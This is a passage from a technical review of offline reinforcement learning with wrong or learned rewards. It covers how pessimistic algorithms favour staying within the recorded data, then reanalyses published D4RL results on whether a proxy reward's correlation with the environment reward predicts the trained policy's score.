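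The right-hand side is the objective of behavioural cloning, so with zero rewards AWR imitates the data. If the data come from an expert, AWR should learn to act like one. Shin and colleagues extend this argument to algorithms such as BCQ, which estimate values but keep the policy close to recorded behaviour.

Imitation can't be the whole explanation, though, because ATAC trained with each of Li and colleagues' wrong rewards did far better than behavioural cloning on hopper-medium.

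### Information in the length of episodes

A constant reward contains information if episodes differ in length. Suppose a state appears equally often with two actions. After the first, the robot stays up for 100 steps, and after the second it falls after 10. With a reward of 1 per step, no penalty for falling, and a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are 63.4 and 9.6, and $V$ is their average, 36.5. If $\beta$ is 20, AWR gives the first action a weight of 3.84 and the second 0.26, so the policy learns to avoid falling, taking the first action about 94 per cent of the time.

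With a reward of −1 per step, all the signs reverse. The best available plan is now to end the episode quickly, and the policy takes the second action 94 per cent of the time.

The audit by Shin and colleagues supports this explanation. Their constant reward was positive on hopper because the robot earns a bonus for staying up. AWR had a higher return with this constant than with zeros on all five hopper datasets, by 28 to 229. On halfcheetah, where every episode has 1,000 steps, the constant did better on three datasets and worse on two. Each run used only three seeds, but the pattern is what one would expect if episode length supplied the information.

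Episode endings don't explain Li and colleagues' results as easily, because their wrong-reward runs on hopper and walker2d had no terminal transitions. Their negated reward was also mostly negative on hopper, so it should have favoured early falls.

### A grid world with a key and lava

Li and colleagues use a small grid world to illustrate another possible explanation. An agent receives a reward of 1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. The recorded data are poor and leave out parts of the grid. Trajectories ended as soon as the agent touched lava and otherwise ran until the time limit. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever, so the data contain a way to continue from the key however long the task lasts.

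Behavioural cloning fails on these data because it copies the bad trajectories along with the good ones. PEVI, the algorithm with a count-based penalty, learns the same policy from zero, random and negated rewards, and that policy reaches the key. In addition to applying the penalty, PEVI starts every value estimate at the lowest possible value and raises it only when the data support a higher one. A trajectory that stops early therefore counts as if the worst possible outcome had followed.

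Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose PEVI plans 20 steps ahead and gives every missing step a reward of −1. The table shows the total reward for three recorded routes, without the count penalties.

| Route | Recorded steps | Missing steps | True reward | Zero | Random (average) | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the lava | 4 | 16 | −17 | −16 | −14 | −15 |
| Wandering until time runs out | 12 | 8 | −8 | −8 | −2 | −8 |
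| To the key, then staying there | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | −1 |

The key has the highest total in every column. The negated reward gives 1 for touching lava, which is too little to make up for 16 missing steps.

Training must treat the missing steps as worse than anything in the recordings. If every recorded step had a reward of −1, all three routes would total −20 and the agent would have no reason to choose the key. Li and colleagues allowed for this in their ATAC experiments by letting estimated values fall to twice the lowest discounted return possible under the rewards.

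### Pessimism as a hidden constraint

Li and colleagues call this effect the survival instinct: a pessimistic algorithm favours policies that stay within the data over the long run, whatever the reward. To state it exactly, write $J_f(\pi)$ for the expected discounted sum of any function $f$ when policy $\pi$ runs. Let $r$ be the environment reward, $\tilde r$ the reward in the dataset (right or wrong), and $c(s,a)$ a cost that is 1 if the data never contain action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm then approximately solves

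$$\max_\pi\; J_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) \le 0.$$

Because the cost is never negative, only policies that stay within the data's support (the state-action pairs the data cover) satisfy the constraint. The algorithm maximises the given reward among those policies, although neither ATAC nor PSPI includes the constraint explicitly.

The constraint applies to the whole future of a policy. Copying a recorded action in each state isn't enough to satisfy it, because the action may lead to a state where the recording stopped. In the grid world, for example, the data include a step towards the lava but nothing after it.

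Li and colleagues prove the result for algorithms they call admissible. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the usual guarantee for pessimistic algorithms, which is that they can compete with any policy that the data cover well. Admissibility is a stronger condition that requires the learned policy to compete with such policies under every reward function that equals $\tilde r$ on the data and takes values between $-R$ and 1 elsewhere. A larger $R$ means more pessimism, since the policy has to do well even if behaviour outside the data earns a large negative reward.

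A shortened version of the proof shows why this keeps the policy within the data. One of the reward functions in question is $\tilde r - \lambda c$, which subtracts a fine of $\lambda$ for each step outside the data (this requires $R \ge \lambda + 1$). Let $\pi^\dagger$ be the best policy that stays within the data and $\hat\pi$ the learned one. The first never pays the fine. If $\hat\pi$ falls short of it by at most $E$ under the fined reward, then

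$$J_{\tilde r}(\pi^\dagger) - \big[J_{\tilde r}(\hat\pi) - \lambda J_c(\hat\pi)\big] \le E.$$

Since $\lambda J_c(\hat\pi)$ can't be negative, $\hat\pi$ collects at most $E$ less of the given reward than $\pi^\dagger$. Rewards between −1 and 1 also limit the difference between any two returns to $2/(1-\gamma)$, so

$$J_c(\hat\pi) \le \frac{E + 2/(1-\gamma)}{\lambda}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a fine of 10,000 and a negligible $E$, the policy spends at most 0.02 discounted steps outside the data. A larger dataset makes $E$ smaller, provided the data cover $\pi^\dagger$ well.

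ATAC and PSPI are admissible, and so are several algorithms that first learn a model of the environment, such as MOPO and MOReL. Li and colleagues show that each algorithm's degree of admissibility rises with its pessimism setting. Their list of admissible algorithms doesn't include IQL, CQL or Decision Transformer.

### Positive data bias

Staying within the data helps only if the policies that do so are good. Li and colleagues measure this by the worst case. Let $\Pi(\tilde r, \delta)$ be the set of policies that come within $\delta$ of solving the constrained problem, both in the reward they collect and in how often they leave the data. A dataset is $1/\epsilon$-positively biased for a class of rewards $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ if, for every $\delta \ge 0$,

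$$\max_{\tilde r \in \tilde{\mathcal R}}\;\max_{\pi \in \Pi(\tilde r,\delta)}\; J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi) \;\le\; \epsilon + O(\delta),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the environment reward. In words, someone may choose any reward in the class and any policy that nearly solves the resulting problem, and that policy will still lose only about $\epsilon$ of the true return. If $\epsilon$ is 0, the bias is infinite. The same dataset can be strongly biased for one class of rewards and hardly at all for a larger class.

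Their main theorem combines the two ideas. It assumes that the data cover $\pi^*$, that the given rewards lie between −1 and 1, and that a policy can't gain much of the given reward by leaving the data very slightly. If the algorithm is pessimistic enough, then with high probability

$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) \le \epsilon + O(\iota),$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(\hat\pi \text{ has left the recorded states by step } t) \le \iota.$$

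The quantity $\iota$ goes to zero as pessimism and the amount of data increase. More data of the same kind does not reduce $\epsilon$, which depends on what behaviour the data contains and on how wrong the reward may be.

The first line limits the loss of return, and the second makes the policy unlikely to visit unfamiliar states. Li and colleagues conclude that offline learning is "doubly robust", meaning it can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data have a positive bias. Offline learning should also be safe without any safety signal, provided that the data contain only safe states and some policy can stay within them.

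### Three sources of bias

The simplest source of this bias is data from an optimal policy. A learned policy can stay within such data only by doing what the optimal policy did, so the bias is infinite for every reward between −1 and 1. If the data come from a deterministic expert that is slightly worse than optimal, a policy trained on a wrong reward falls short of optimal by about as much as the expert does.

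Pessimistic training and imitation succeed under different conditions. Suppose an expert takes a terrible action once in a thousand steps. Behavioural cloning will copy the mistake about as rarely, and its policy will be nearly as good as the expert's. But the terrible action is in the data, so a policy trained pessimistically on a wrong reward could take it every time and still satisfy the constraint.

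A second source is length bias, in which longer recorded trajectories are closer to optimal behaviour. It often arises because someone stops a recording when things go wrong. Li and colleagues show that either of two rules is enough to produce it. Under the first, every recorded reward is within $\epsilon'$ of the highest possible reward. If the highest reward is 1 and the operator stops recording whenever the reward drops below 0.9, any policy that stays within the data earns at least 0.9 per step, even if it was trained to earn as little as possible. Under the second, the best possible continuation after each recorded action is at most $\epsilon'$ worse than it would have been after the best action.

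Neither rule requires the data to come from a good policy. A clumsy robot with an attentive operator can produce positively biased recordings, though the data must also cover a good way to continue.

The third source is a reward that ranks policies correctly within the data. Li and colleagues require some potential $h(s)$ for which the shaped environment reward,

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s),$$

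is within $\epsilon_1$ of $\tilde r(s,a)$ at every recorded state-action pair. Elsewhere the error can be much larger, as long as it is finite. The loss is then at most about $2\epsilon_1/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.01, this is 2, when the highest possible return is 100. The correct reward is the special case in which both $h$ and the error are zero.

### Do the experiments fit?

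If the explanation is right, policies trained on wrong rewards should stay upright longer than the robots in the recordings. On hopper-medium, the recorded robots lasted 457 steps on average and behavioural cloning lasted 541. With each of the three wrong rewards, ATAC lasted between 997 and 1,000 steps, out of a maximum of 1,000. With the true reward, it lasted 808 steps.

Survival is enough to explain ATAC's scores on this dataset. D4RL's scale for hopper assigns a score of 0 to a return of about −20 and 100 to a return of about 3,234, so the average recorded score of 44.3 corresponds to a return of about 1,420, or 3.1 per step. A robot that earned the same amount per step for 1,000 steps would score about 96. With wrong rewards, ATAC scored between 91.5 and 94.0. In Li and colleagues' plot of the recordings, scores also rise almost in proportion to episode length.

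On hopper-medium-replay, which has more varied recordings, PSPI kept the robot up for at least 995 steps with every wrong reward, five times the average in the recordings. But it scored only 31.0 with the negated reward and 32.4 with zeros. A robot that stands still for 1,000 steps collects about 1,000 from the bonus for staying up, which is a score of about 31, so PSPI had apparently learned to stand still. The survival instinct was present, but the positive bias was much weaker.

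The Maze2D data is even more varied. It records an agent travelling between random destinations, so staying within the data doesn't indicate which destination is right. This fits Shin and colleagues' finding that policies trained with trivial rewards did badly on the mazes.

Halfcheetah episodes never end early, so good and bad behaviour produce episodes of the same length. Li and colleagues report that, in most cases, policies trained there with wrong rewards performed at best about as well as the recorded behaviour or behavioural cloning. The expert dataset is an exception because it has the first kind of bias. On that dataset, ATAC, PSPI, IQL and CQL all scored at least 88 with every wrong reward.

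Removing terminal transitions from the data provides another check, because a robot trained with them can fall over and still stay within the data. On hopper-random, ATAC kept the robot up for only 79 steps with the true reward. When Li and colleagues removed the terminal transitions and kept the true reward, it lasted 567 steps. With the negated reward, it lasted 959 steps and scored 30.5, again about what a robot would get for standing still.

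Li and colleagues also tested whether pessimism makes policies safe. For 16 datasets from the SafetyGymnasium benchmark, they deleted every transition with a safety cost and ran ATAC and PSPI on the rest, giving the algorithms no other information about safety. ATAC kept within the cost limit on nine datasets and PSPI on six. The best published results from specialised safe algorithms, chosen separately for each dataset, were within the limit on seven. However, on all four tasks that involve circling, the costs for both ATAC and PSPI were about two to six times the limit. Each result comes from only three seeds, and Li and colleagues call the results preliminary.

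The evidence from IQL and CQL is harder to interpret. With wrong rewards, IQL policies lasted between 539 and 631 steps on hopper-medium, not much longer than behavioural cloning, and CQL policies lasted between 87 and 322 steps on walker2d-medium, where the robots in the recorded data averaged 840. Neither algorithm has been proved admissible, which could explain these results. Unstable training is at least as likely a cause, because CQL lasted only 130 steps on walker2d-medium even with the true reward once the terminal transitions were removed.

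Even a proof of admissibility doesn't guarantee survival in practice. With random rewards on hopper-medium-expert, PSPI lasted 546 steps, fewer than the 622 steps of the robots in the dataset. The theorem assumes that the algorithm can find a policy that stays within the data, and a neural network may fail to find one. The theorem also doesn't cover Decision Transformer. Li and colleagues suggest that it may have been insensitive to the reward because it doesn't explicitly maximise returns.

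### When a correct reward fails

The same preference for long recordings can work against the task. Li and colleagues warn that if the data is biased against what the user wants, even the right reward will not produce the right behaviour.

The grid world can be modified to show this. Suppose that the operator stops recording as soon as the agent touches the key, after 5 steps, but keeps recording until the end if the agent falls into the lava. With the true reward, the route to the key now totals $1 - 15 = -14$ and the route to the lava totals −1, so a pessimistic agent trained on the true reward goes to the lava.

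This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the data cover the best policy. Here the best policy goes to the key and stays there, but the data don't show what happens after the first touch. A terminal marker at the key, like the one in Li and colleagues' robot-arm tasks, would solve the problem, because the agent could then stay there forever.

Li and colleagues also point out that relabelling can't easily remove a bias that comes from coverage. For instance, a policy trained on a dataset that reflects a gender or racial bias may keep the bias even after someone corrects the rewards.

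### Related theory

Before Li and colleagues' work, *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) studied a milder case in which some transitions have correct rewards and many have none. Yu and colleagues found that setting the missing rewards to zero often works well, without any reward model. The zeros distort the reward, but the extra transitions give the algorithm more data and change how well the dataset covers the policies it considers. They analyse when the benefits outweigh the distortion. Their result relies on the correctly labelled part of the data, which Li and colleagues do without.

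*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) also considers datasets with only some rewards, and analyses PEVI in environments that are linear in known features $\phi(s,a)$. One part of its error bound averages the quantity

$$\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}$$

over the state-action pairs that a policy visits. The matrix $\Lambda$ is built from all transitions, with or without rewards, so this quantity measures how thinly the data cover a pair and doesn't depend on the labels. The reward matters to this term only through the choice of policy. To control that dependence, the analysis relies on PEVI's pessimism to keep the policy within the data. It thus uses the survival instinct as a step in an argument about labelling, and leaves open whether the policies that survive are any good.

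Research outside robotics also gives some support to the idea that varied data need a better reward. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trains offline algorithms to schedule jobs, with a reward that tracks how much each decision delays the completion of the whole schedule. Training on random schedules worked better than training on narrower data. The paper's explanation is that random schedules show the results of many more alternative decisions. But the advantage shrank or reversed when the reward no longer matched the objective or when the trajectories were incomplete.

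### Ranking policies within the data

A pessimistic algorithm chooses among the policies that can stay within the data, so the proxy has to rank those policies well. A correlation over recorded transitions does not measure that ranking directly. It depends on how the two rewards vary across the data, and it does not show which transitions are missing or which recorded actions lead to a dead end.

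In the data from the operator who stops recording at rewards below 0.9, the negated reward has a correlation of −1 with the environment reward, yet a policy that maximises the negated reward without leaving the data loses at most 0.1 per step. If the operator had never intervened and the recordings covered behaviour with rewards from 0 to 1, the correlation would still be −1, but the policy could earn 0.

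A high correlation can also be misleading when the data contain an action that the proxy reward overrates. In the earlier problem with three actions, a constraint to stay within the data doesn't rule out the overrated action C.

On Hopper-medium-expert, the dataset from the opening comparison, the reward at each step may matter little. The robot trained with IQL stayed up for 535 steps with zero rewards, 883 with the negated reward and 980 with the true one. Dividing the returns by these lengths gives about 3.2, 3.5 and 3.6 per step, so nearly all of the difference in score comes from how long the robot stays up. The theorem doesn't cover IQL, so it doesn't explain why the robot stayed up so long with the negated reward. Li and colleagues say only that such algorithms can sometimes be pessimistic enough.

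Episode length may explain why training can succeed with Preference Transformer's reward despite its correlation of −0.09. If the terminal transitions stay in the data and the learned rewards are positive on average, the robot would learn to stay up even from pure noise, because longer episodes collect more reward. Pearson's coefficient can't show whether this happened, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it. A simple first test would be to check whether the relabelled rewards are positive on average.

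## Correlation and policy return side by side in published results

Rajaram and colleagues measured the proxy's correlation and the trained policy's score for 72 combinations of dataset, label quality and method. In one of these, Preference Transformer on hopper-medium-expert, the correlation was −0.09 and the score was 89.6.

Rajaram and colleagues reversed 0, 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the non-tied human labels for six D4RL datasets. At 40 per cent, these labels match the original judgements only slightly more often than chance. They built three proxies from each set of labels: Preference Transformer (PT), SARA, and PT with adaptive denoising training (PT+ADT). PT+ADT ignores up to 30 per cent of the labelled pairs, choosing those the model currently fits worst because their labels are the most likely to be wrong. They then trained policies on each proxy with IQL, using eight random seeds.

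Each entry below gives the proxy's average correlation with the environment reward, followed by the policy's normalised score. The oracle policy's score is in brackets after the dataset's name.

| Dataset (oracle) | Labels reversed | PT | PT+ADT | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay (92.3) | 0% | 0.04 / 74.5 | 0.08 / 80.2 | 0.39 / 84.7 |
| | 10% | 0.08 / 86.3 | 0.06 / 77.1 | 0.19 / 83.7 |
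| | 20% | 0.03 / 49.8 | 0.04 / 62.9 | 0.36 / 82.9 |
| | 40% | −0.04 / 58.7 | −0.03 / 53.9 | 0.02 / 65.8 |
| hopper-medium-expert (80.8) | 0% | −0.09 / 89.6 | 0.14 / 71.3 | 0.55 / 80.5 |
| | 10% | −0.01 / 78.5 | 0.16 / 80.7 | 0.28 / 85.0 |
| | 20% | 0.08 / 68.1 | 0.02 / 79.0 | 0.14 / 85.2 |
| | 40% | 0.04 / 53.1 | 0.06 / 70.0 | 0.13 / 83.4 |
| walker2d-medium-replay (77.5) | 0% | 0.34 / 74.4 | 0.50 / 75.7 | 0.73 / 78.2 |
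| | 10% | 0.27 / 74.6 | 0.36 / 64.4 | 0.70 / 78.2 |
| | 20% | 0.19 / 71.7 | 0.36 / 74.4 | 0.56 / 76.3 |
| | 40% | 0.04 / 61.5 | 0.12 / 67.9 | 0.32 / 68.3 |
| walker2d-medium-expert (107.6) | 0% | 0.50 / 109.7 | 0.73 / 110.0 | 0.84 / 108.4 |
| | 10% | 0.33 / 109.9 | 0.65 / 109.9 | 0.86 / 108.7 |
| | 20% | 0.11 / 109.4 | 0.48 / 109.5 | 0.81 / 108.4 |
| | 40% | −0.14 / 93.7 | −0.09 / 89.8 | 0.51 / 109.0 |
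| kitchen-partial (44.9) | 0% | 0.22 / 59.5 | 0.13 / 61.7 | 0.39 / 64.8 |
| | 10% | 0.07 / 59.3 | −0.01 / 60.3 | 0.36 / 62.5 |
| | 20% | −0.10 / 58.6 | −0.15 / 60.6 | 0.30 / 64.2 |
| | 40% | −0.15 / 50.9 | −0.18 / 58.7 | 0.22 / 54.7 |
| kitchen-mixed (54.0) | 0% | 0.01 / 53.3 | −0.10 / 53.5 | 0.06 / 50.5 |
| | 10% | −0.26 / 53.4 | −0.34 / 48.7 | −0.14 / 50.3 |
| | 20% | −0.26 / 44.7 | −0.44 / 41.6 | 0.03 / 49.0 |
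| | 40% | −0.24 / 49.5 | −0.49 / 46.4 | 0.02 / 42.7 |

SARA has the highest correlation in all 24 rows and the highest score in 15 of them. A method picked at random from the three would have the highest score in about eight. At first sight, the better correlated proxy tends to give the better policy.

In 28 of the 72 combinations, the policy trained on a proxy reward scored higher than the oracle policy, which was trained on the environment reward. The oracle policy should score highest if correlation predicts the score, because the environment reward has a correlation of 1 with itself. On kitchen-partial, all 12 proxy-trained policies scored higher than the oracle, including the one trained on Preference Transformer's reward with 40 per cent of the labels reversed and a correlation of −0.15.

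### High scores from poorly correlated proxies

Commenting on the hopper-medium-expert result, Rajaram and colleagues suggest that a Bradley-Terry reward can train a better policy than the environment reward does when the labels are good and the data contain a lot of expert behaviour. Preference Transformer scored 89.6 on this dataset, compared with 80.8 for the oracle policy.

But the oracle score of 80.8 is low for this dataset and has a standard deviation of 44.5. Li and colleagues' oracle policy scored 109.2 with IQL on the same data, after they had tuned the settings. DPPO, An and colleagues' method for training a policy from preferences without a reward function, scored 108.1 in Rajaram and colleagues' own experiment. Beating 80.8 is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward was better than the true one.

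Preference Transformer's score is uncertain too. Kim and colleagues reported 69.0, about 20 points lower, for the same method, dataset and human labels. The gap between Preference Transformer and SARA is only nine points. The standard error of that gap would be about 20 points if all the variation in the published standard deviations came from differences between training runs, and about 2 if nearly all of it came from differences between episodes.

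PT+ADT is another test of the explanation, since it is also a Bradley-Terry reward and used the same unaltered labels. It scored 71.3, below the oracle policy. The test is imperfect because PT+ADT can discard up to 30 of the 100 labelled pairs even when all the labels are correct.

The results with reversed labels give the explanation some support. As the share of reversed labels rose from 0 to 40 per cent, Preference Transformer's score on hopper-medium-expert fell steadily from 89.6 to 53.1, so good labels apparently did help. But its correlation meanwhile rose from −0.09 to 0.04, so Pearson's coefficient didn't reflect whatever the reward lost when the labels got worse. SARA's correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.13, while its score rose slightly, from 80.5 to 83.4.

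Another Bradley-Terry reward held up much better when labels were reversed. To test whether SARA needs to encode whole sets of segments, Rajaram and colleagues built a version that encodes segments individually and fits a Bradley-Terry reward to the encodings. On hopper-medium-expert, it scored 80.7, 86.9 and 79.9 with 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the labels reversed. They suggest that the 86.9 may be due to the many expert trajectories in the dataset. If so, some of the other high scores could be too. In Li and colleagues' controls, IQL scored 94.5 on the same dataset even with the negated environment reward.

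The spread between seeds also suggests that the correlation had little effect on this dataset. Rajaram and colleagues used each seed for both the SARA encoder and the policy, so each policy learned from a different version of the proxy.

| Labels reversed (SARA, hopper-medium-expert) | Standard deviation of correlation | Standard deviation of score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.14 | 48.1 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 32.4 |
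| 20% | 0.55 | 17.0 |
| 40% | 0.38 | 26.2 |

The scores vary least where the correlations vary most, the opposite of what we would expect if the correlation determined the score. The eight individual pairs behind each average would settle this more directly, because all eight share the same method and label quality, but Rajaram and colleagues report only averages and standard deviations.

Their explanation doesn't fit kitchen-mixed. With 10 per cent of the labels reversed, Preference Transformer's correlation was −0.26, but its policy scored 53.4, almost the same as the oracle policy's 54.0. Some of the labels were wrong, and Rajaram and colleagues say the kitchen tasks require an algorithm to stitch together parts of different trajectories, so the data are hardly a set of complete expert demonstrations. With unaltered labels, the correlation was 0.27 higher, at 0.01, but the score was almost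 unchanged at 53.3. With 20 per cent reversed, the correlation was again −0.26, but the score was 44.7, nearly nine points lower than with 10 per cent reversed.

A simpler explanation for the kitchen-mixed result would be that the dataset is insensitive to the reward. In Shin and colleagues' audit, AWR did at least as well on kitchen-mixed with a constant reward as with the environment reward. But Rajaram and colleagues used IQL, and neither their paper nor its supplement includes a wrong-reward control.

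### The association within each dataset

All the results can be analyzed the same way, by computing Pearson's coefficient between the proxies' correlations and the policies' scores. Below, "association" means this coefficient, and "correlation" still means the agreement between a proxy and the environment reward.

Pooling all 72 combinations gives an association of 0.68, but this figure is misleading because about four-fifths of the covariance comes from differences between datasets, which may have nothing to do with the proxies. For example, walker2d-medium-expert has high correlations and high scores, while kitchen-mixed has low correlations and low scores. Such differences don't help in choosing between two proxies for hopper.

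The next table therefore treats each dataset separately. Each association uses 12 combinations, three methods at four levels of label noise.

| Dataset | Association | Rough 95% interval | Rows where the best correlated proxy scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 0.68 | 0.17 to 0.90 | 3 of 4 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 0.15 | −0.47 to 0.66 | 3 of 4 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 0.78 | 0.37 to 0.93 | 4 of 4 |
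| walker2d-medium-expert | 0.74 | 0.28 to 0.92 | 1 of 4 |
| kitchen-partial | 0.56 | −0.02 to 0.86 | 3 of 4 |
| kitchen-mixed | 0.37 | −0.26 to 0.78 | 1 of 4 |

All six associations are positive, and three are fairly strong. The intervals are wide, and they still understate the uncertainty because they assume that the 12 combinations are independent. All 12 share a dataset, and many share most of their labels.

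The association of 0.74 on walker2d-medium-expert depends on two combinations. With 40 per cent of the labels reversed, PT and PT+ADT had slightly negative correlations and scored 93.7 and 89.8. Without those two, the association is −0.52. The other ten combinations had correlations from 0.11 to 0.86 but all scored between 108.3 and 110.0, so this negative value reflects differences too small to matter. On this dataset, a researcher could have used the correlation to spot the two failures but not to choose among the rest.

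The Hopper-medium-replay results better support using the correlation. The association between correlation and policy score there doesn't depend on SARA, since it is 0.78 for PT and PT+ADT alone. However, the correlations of these eight proxies all lie between −0.04 and 0.08, while their policies' scores range from 49.8 to 86.3. PT scored 86.3 with a correlation of 0.08 and 49.8 with a correlation of 0.03. Both correlations had a standard deviation of 0.03 across seeds, so a researcher who trained only one proxy of each kind could easily have ranked them in the wrong order.

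### Label noise and method as confounders

Reversing labels usually lowers a proxy's correlation with the environment reward, but it may also cause the proxy to make larger errors on rare behaviour or reward longer episodes less. Any of these changes could lower the policy's score. Correlation and score could therefore fall together as more labels are reversed, even if the correlation itself didn't affect the score.

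The averages over all six datasets and three methods show both quantities falling:

| Labels reversed | Average correlation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 76.7 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 76.2 |
| 20% | 0.14 | 72.0 |
| 40% | 0.01 | 65.4 |

Between 0 and 40 per cent noise, both the correlation and the score fell in 15 of the 18 pairings of method and dataset. However, reversing the first 10 per cent of labels lowered the average correlation by a third and the average score by only half a point.

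Differences between the methods also make it hard to isolate the effect of correlation. Averaged over all datasets and noise levels, SARA's correlation was 0.36 and its score 76.1, compared with 0.04 and 70.5 for PT and 0.09 and 71.2 for PT+ADT. SARA also accounts for the 15 rows in which the best correlated proxy scored highest. Its higher correlation may explain its higher scores, but its reward also differs from the other two in ways that could help a policy regardless of correlation. The reward is a cosine, so no single transition can receive an enormous reward, and it summarises the whole trajectory so far, so it probably changes more smoothly from step to step.

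Comparing PT with PT+ADT avoids this problem, because both use the same kind of reward model and differ only in which labels they ignore. The one with the higher correlation gave the better policy in 13 of the 24 rows, about as often as expected by chance. On kitchen-partial, it gave the worse policy in all four rows. Several of the differences in correlation are tiny, so this comparison would miss a weak relationship, but it does not support a strong one.

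One can also remove the average effects of method and noise from all 12 combinations by subtracting, within each dataset, the method's average and the noise level's average from each figure, then adding back the overall average. The result shows how far each combination is from the value expected for its method and noise level. For example, Preference Transformer's correlation on hopper-medium-expert with unaltered labels was 0.17 lower than expected, but its score was 13.8 points higher than expected.

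| Dataset | Association | Association with method and noise averages removed |
|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 0.15 | −0.75 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| kitchen-partial | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| kitchen-mixed | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The association falls on every dataset after adjusting for method and noise level. Pooled across all six datasets, it is −0.02, compared with 0.47 when only the differences between datasets are removed. So a proxy that correlated unusually well with the environment reward for its method and noise level did not, on average, train an unusually good policy.

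This adjustment may remove too much, because if reversed labels lower the score by lowering the correlation, subtracting the noise averages hides a real effect. It also leaves very little data. With 12 combinations and this many averages removed, an association would have to be about 0.75 in either direction to reach the usual 5 per cent significance level. Only hopper-medium-expert comes close, and its association has the wrong sign. Rajaram and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with a moderate effect of correlation on some datasets, but they can't separate that effect from those of label noise and method.

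### Is SARA's advantage in score significant?

Rajaram and colleagues report that SARA scores significantly higher than all three alternatives. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods by size and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative differences. With the 24 rows as separate observations, the p-values were 0.0065 against PT, 0.0016 against PT+ADT and 0.0011 against DPPO.

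The test assumes that the rows are independent, but each dataset supplies four rows that use the same recordings and mostly the same labels. A dataset that happens to suit SARA can therefore contribute four wins.

A more cautious version averages each method's scores over the four noise levels and compares the six datasets:

| SARA compared with | Average difference | p-value, 24 rows | p-value, 6 datasets |
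|---|---|---|---|
| PT | +5.5 | 0.0065 | 0.06 |
| PT+ADT | +4.9 | 0.0016 | 0.03 |
| DPPO | +14.9 | 0.0011 | 0.06 |

With only six datasets, the lowest p-value this test can give is 0.03. SARA did better on average on five of the six datasets against PT and DPPO, and on all six against PT+ADT, so its advantage may well be real, but the evidence is much weaker than a p-value of 0.001 suggests. Even a certain advantage would not show that SARA's correlation caused it.

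One experiment in the supplement comes close to a wrong-reward control, though Rajaram and colleagues intended it to test transfer between robots. They trained SARA on labels for the one-legged hopper, then used it to compute rewards for walker2d-medium-replay. To make the hopper's data fit a two-legged robot, they copied its joint angles, velocities and torques to both legs. A good walker doesn't move its legs in unison, and they acknowledge that the mapping is physically unrealistic. The resulting policy still scored only slightly lower than one trained with SARA on labels for walker2d.

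Rajaram and colleagues conclude that preferences can transfer to a more complex robot. Both robots are meant to move forward and stay upright, so some transfer is plausible. But the policy might have done well because almost any reward works on this dataset with IQL. A run with zero or random rewards would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

### Evidence from other methods

Researchers in this area commonly expect poorly estimated step rewards to lead to poor policies. *Flow to Better*, which Rajaram and colleagues cite as a precedent for their correlation check, argues that errors in step rewards learned from labels on whole trajectories can misguide offline training. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same reason for introducing a new kind of step reward.

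Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that offline algorithms can join parts of different recordings into a new route, and that if the proxy overrates some steps, the algorithm will join parts that look better than they are. On this account, overestimates are worse than underestimates. A correlation coefficient doesn't distinguish between the two. In the earlier three-action problem, it was the same whether the proxy overrated or underrated the rare action C.

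On box-close, Choi and colleagues trained a plain Bradley-Terry model and their own method, LiRE, with 500 labels each. LiRE's rewards for 25-step segments correlated better with the environment reward, and its policies also succeeded more often, closing the box in 22.7 per cent of attempts compared with 10.3 per cent for the plain model. Success on this dataset clearly depends on a good reward, unlike on several of the D4RL datasets. IQL succeeded in 93.4 per cent of attempts with the environment reward and in less than 1 per cent with zero, random or negated rewards.

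The comparison involves only two methods, and the difference in correlation can't fully explain the results on this task. When Choi and colleagues also replaced the exponential in LiRE's preference formula with a linear function, the success rate more than doubled, to 51.5 per cent. They suspect that this change helped the policy tell optimal from nearly optimal behaviour by widening the gaps between the best segments.

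The linear function's advantage disappeared when the reward model was trained for longer. After 5,000 passes through the labels instead of 300, LiRE succeeded in 83.1 per cent of attempts with the exponential function and 76.6 per cent with the linear one. The plain model reached 31.8 per cent with the exponential function, so LiRE's ranked lists still helped after longer training.

Another of Choi and colleagues' tasks supports part of Rajaram and colleagues' explanation for Preference Transformer's high score. In this task, a robot arm has to press a button from above, with a wall in the way. IQL succeeded in 56.3 per cent of attempts with the environment reward and in 79.1 per cent with a reward that LiRE learned from 500 labels. Wrong rewards led to success in less than 2 per cent of attempts, so the result can't be due to a dataset that produces good policies whatever the reward. A learned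 reward can therefore train a better policy than the environment reward even when success depends heavily on the reward.

The measure of success partly explains this result. Choi and colleagues counted how often the arm completed the task, not how much environment reward it collected, and a reward that is useful for scoring behaviour step by step may not be the best one for learning to finish. Ranking the two rewards by correlation with the environment reward would have picked the environment reward itself, which correlates perfectly but led to the lower success rate.

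## Choosing datasets and designing a test that can answer the question

To test whether correlation predicts a policy's return, a researcher needs a dataset on which better rewards lead to better policies. Many D4RL datasets don't meet this requirement, so Choi and colleagues recorded their own datasets before comparing reward-learning methods.

### Recordings on which wrong rewards fail

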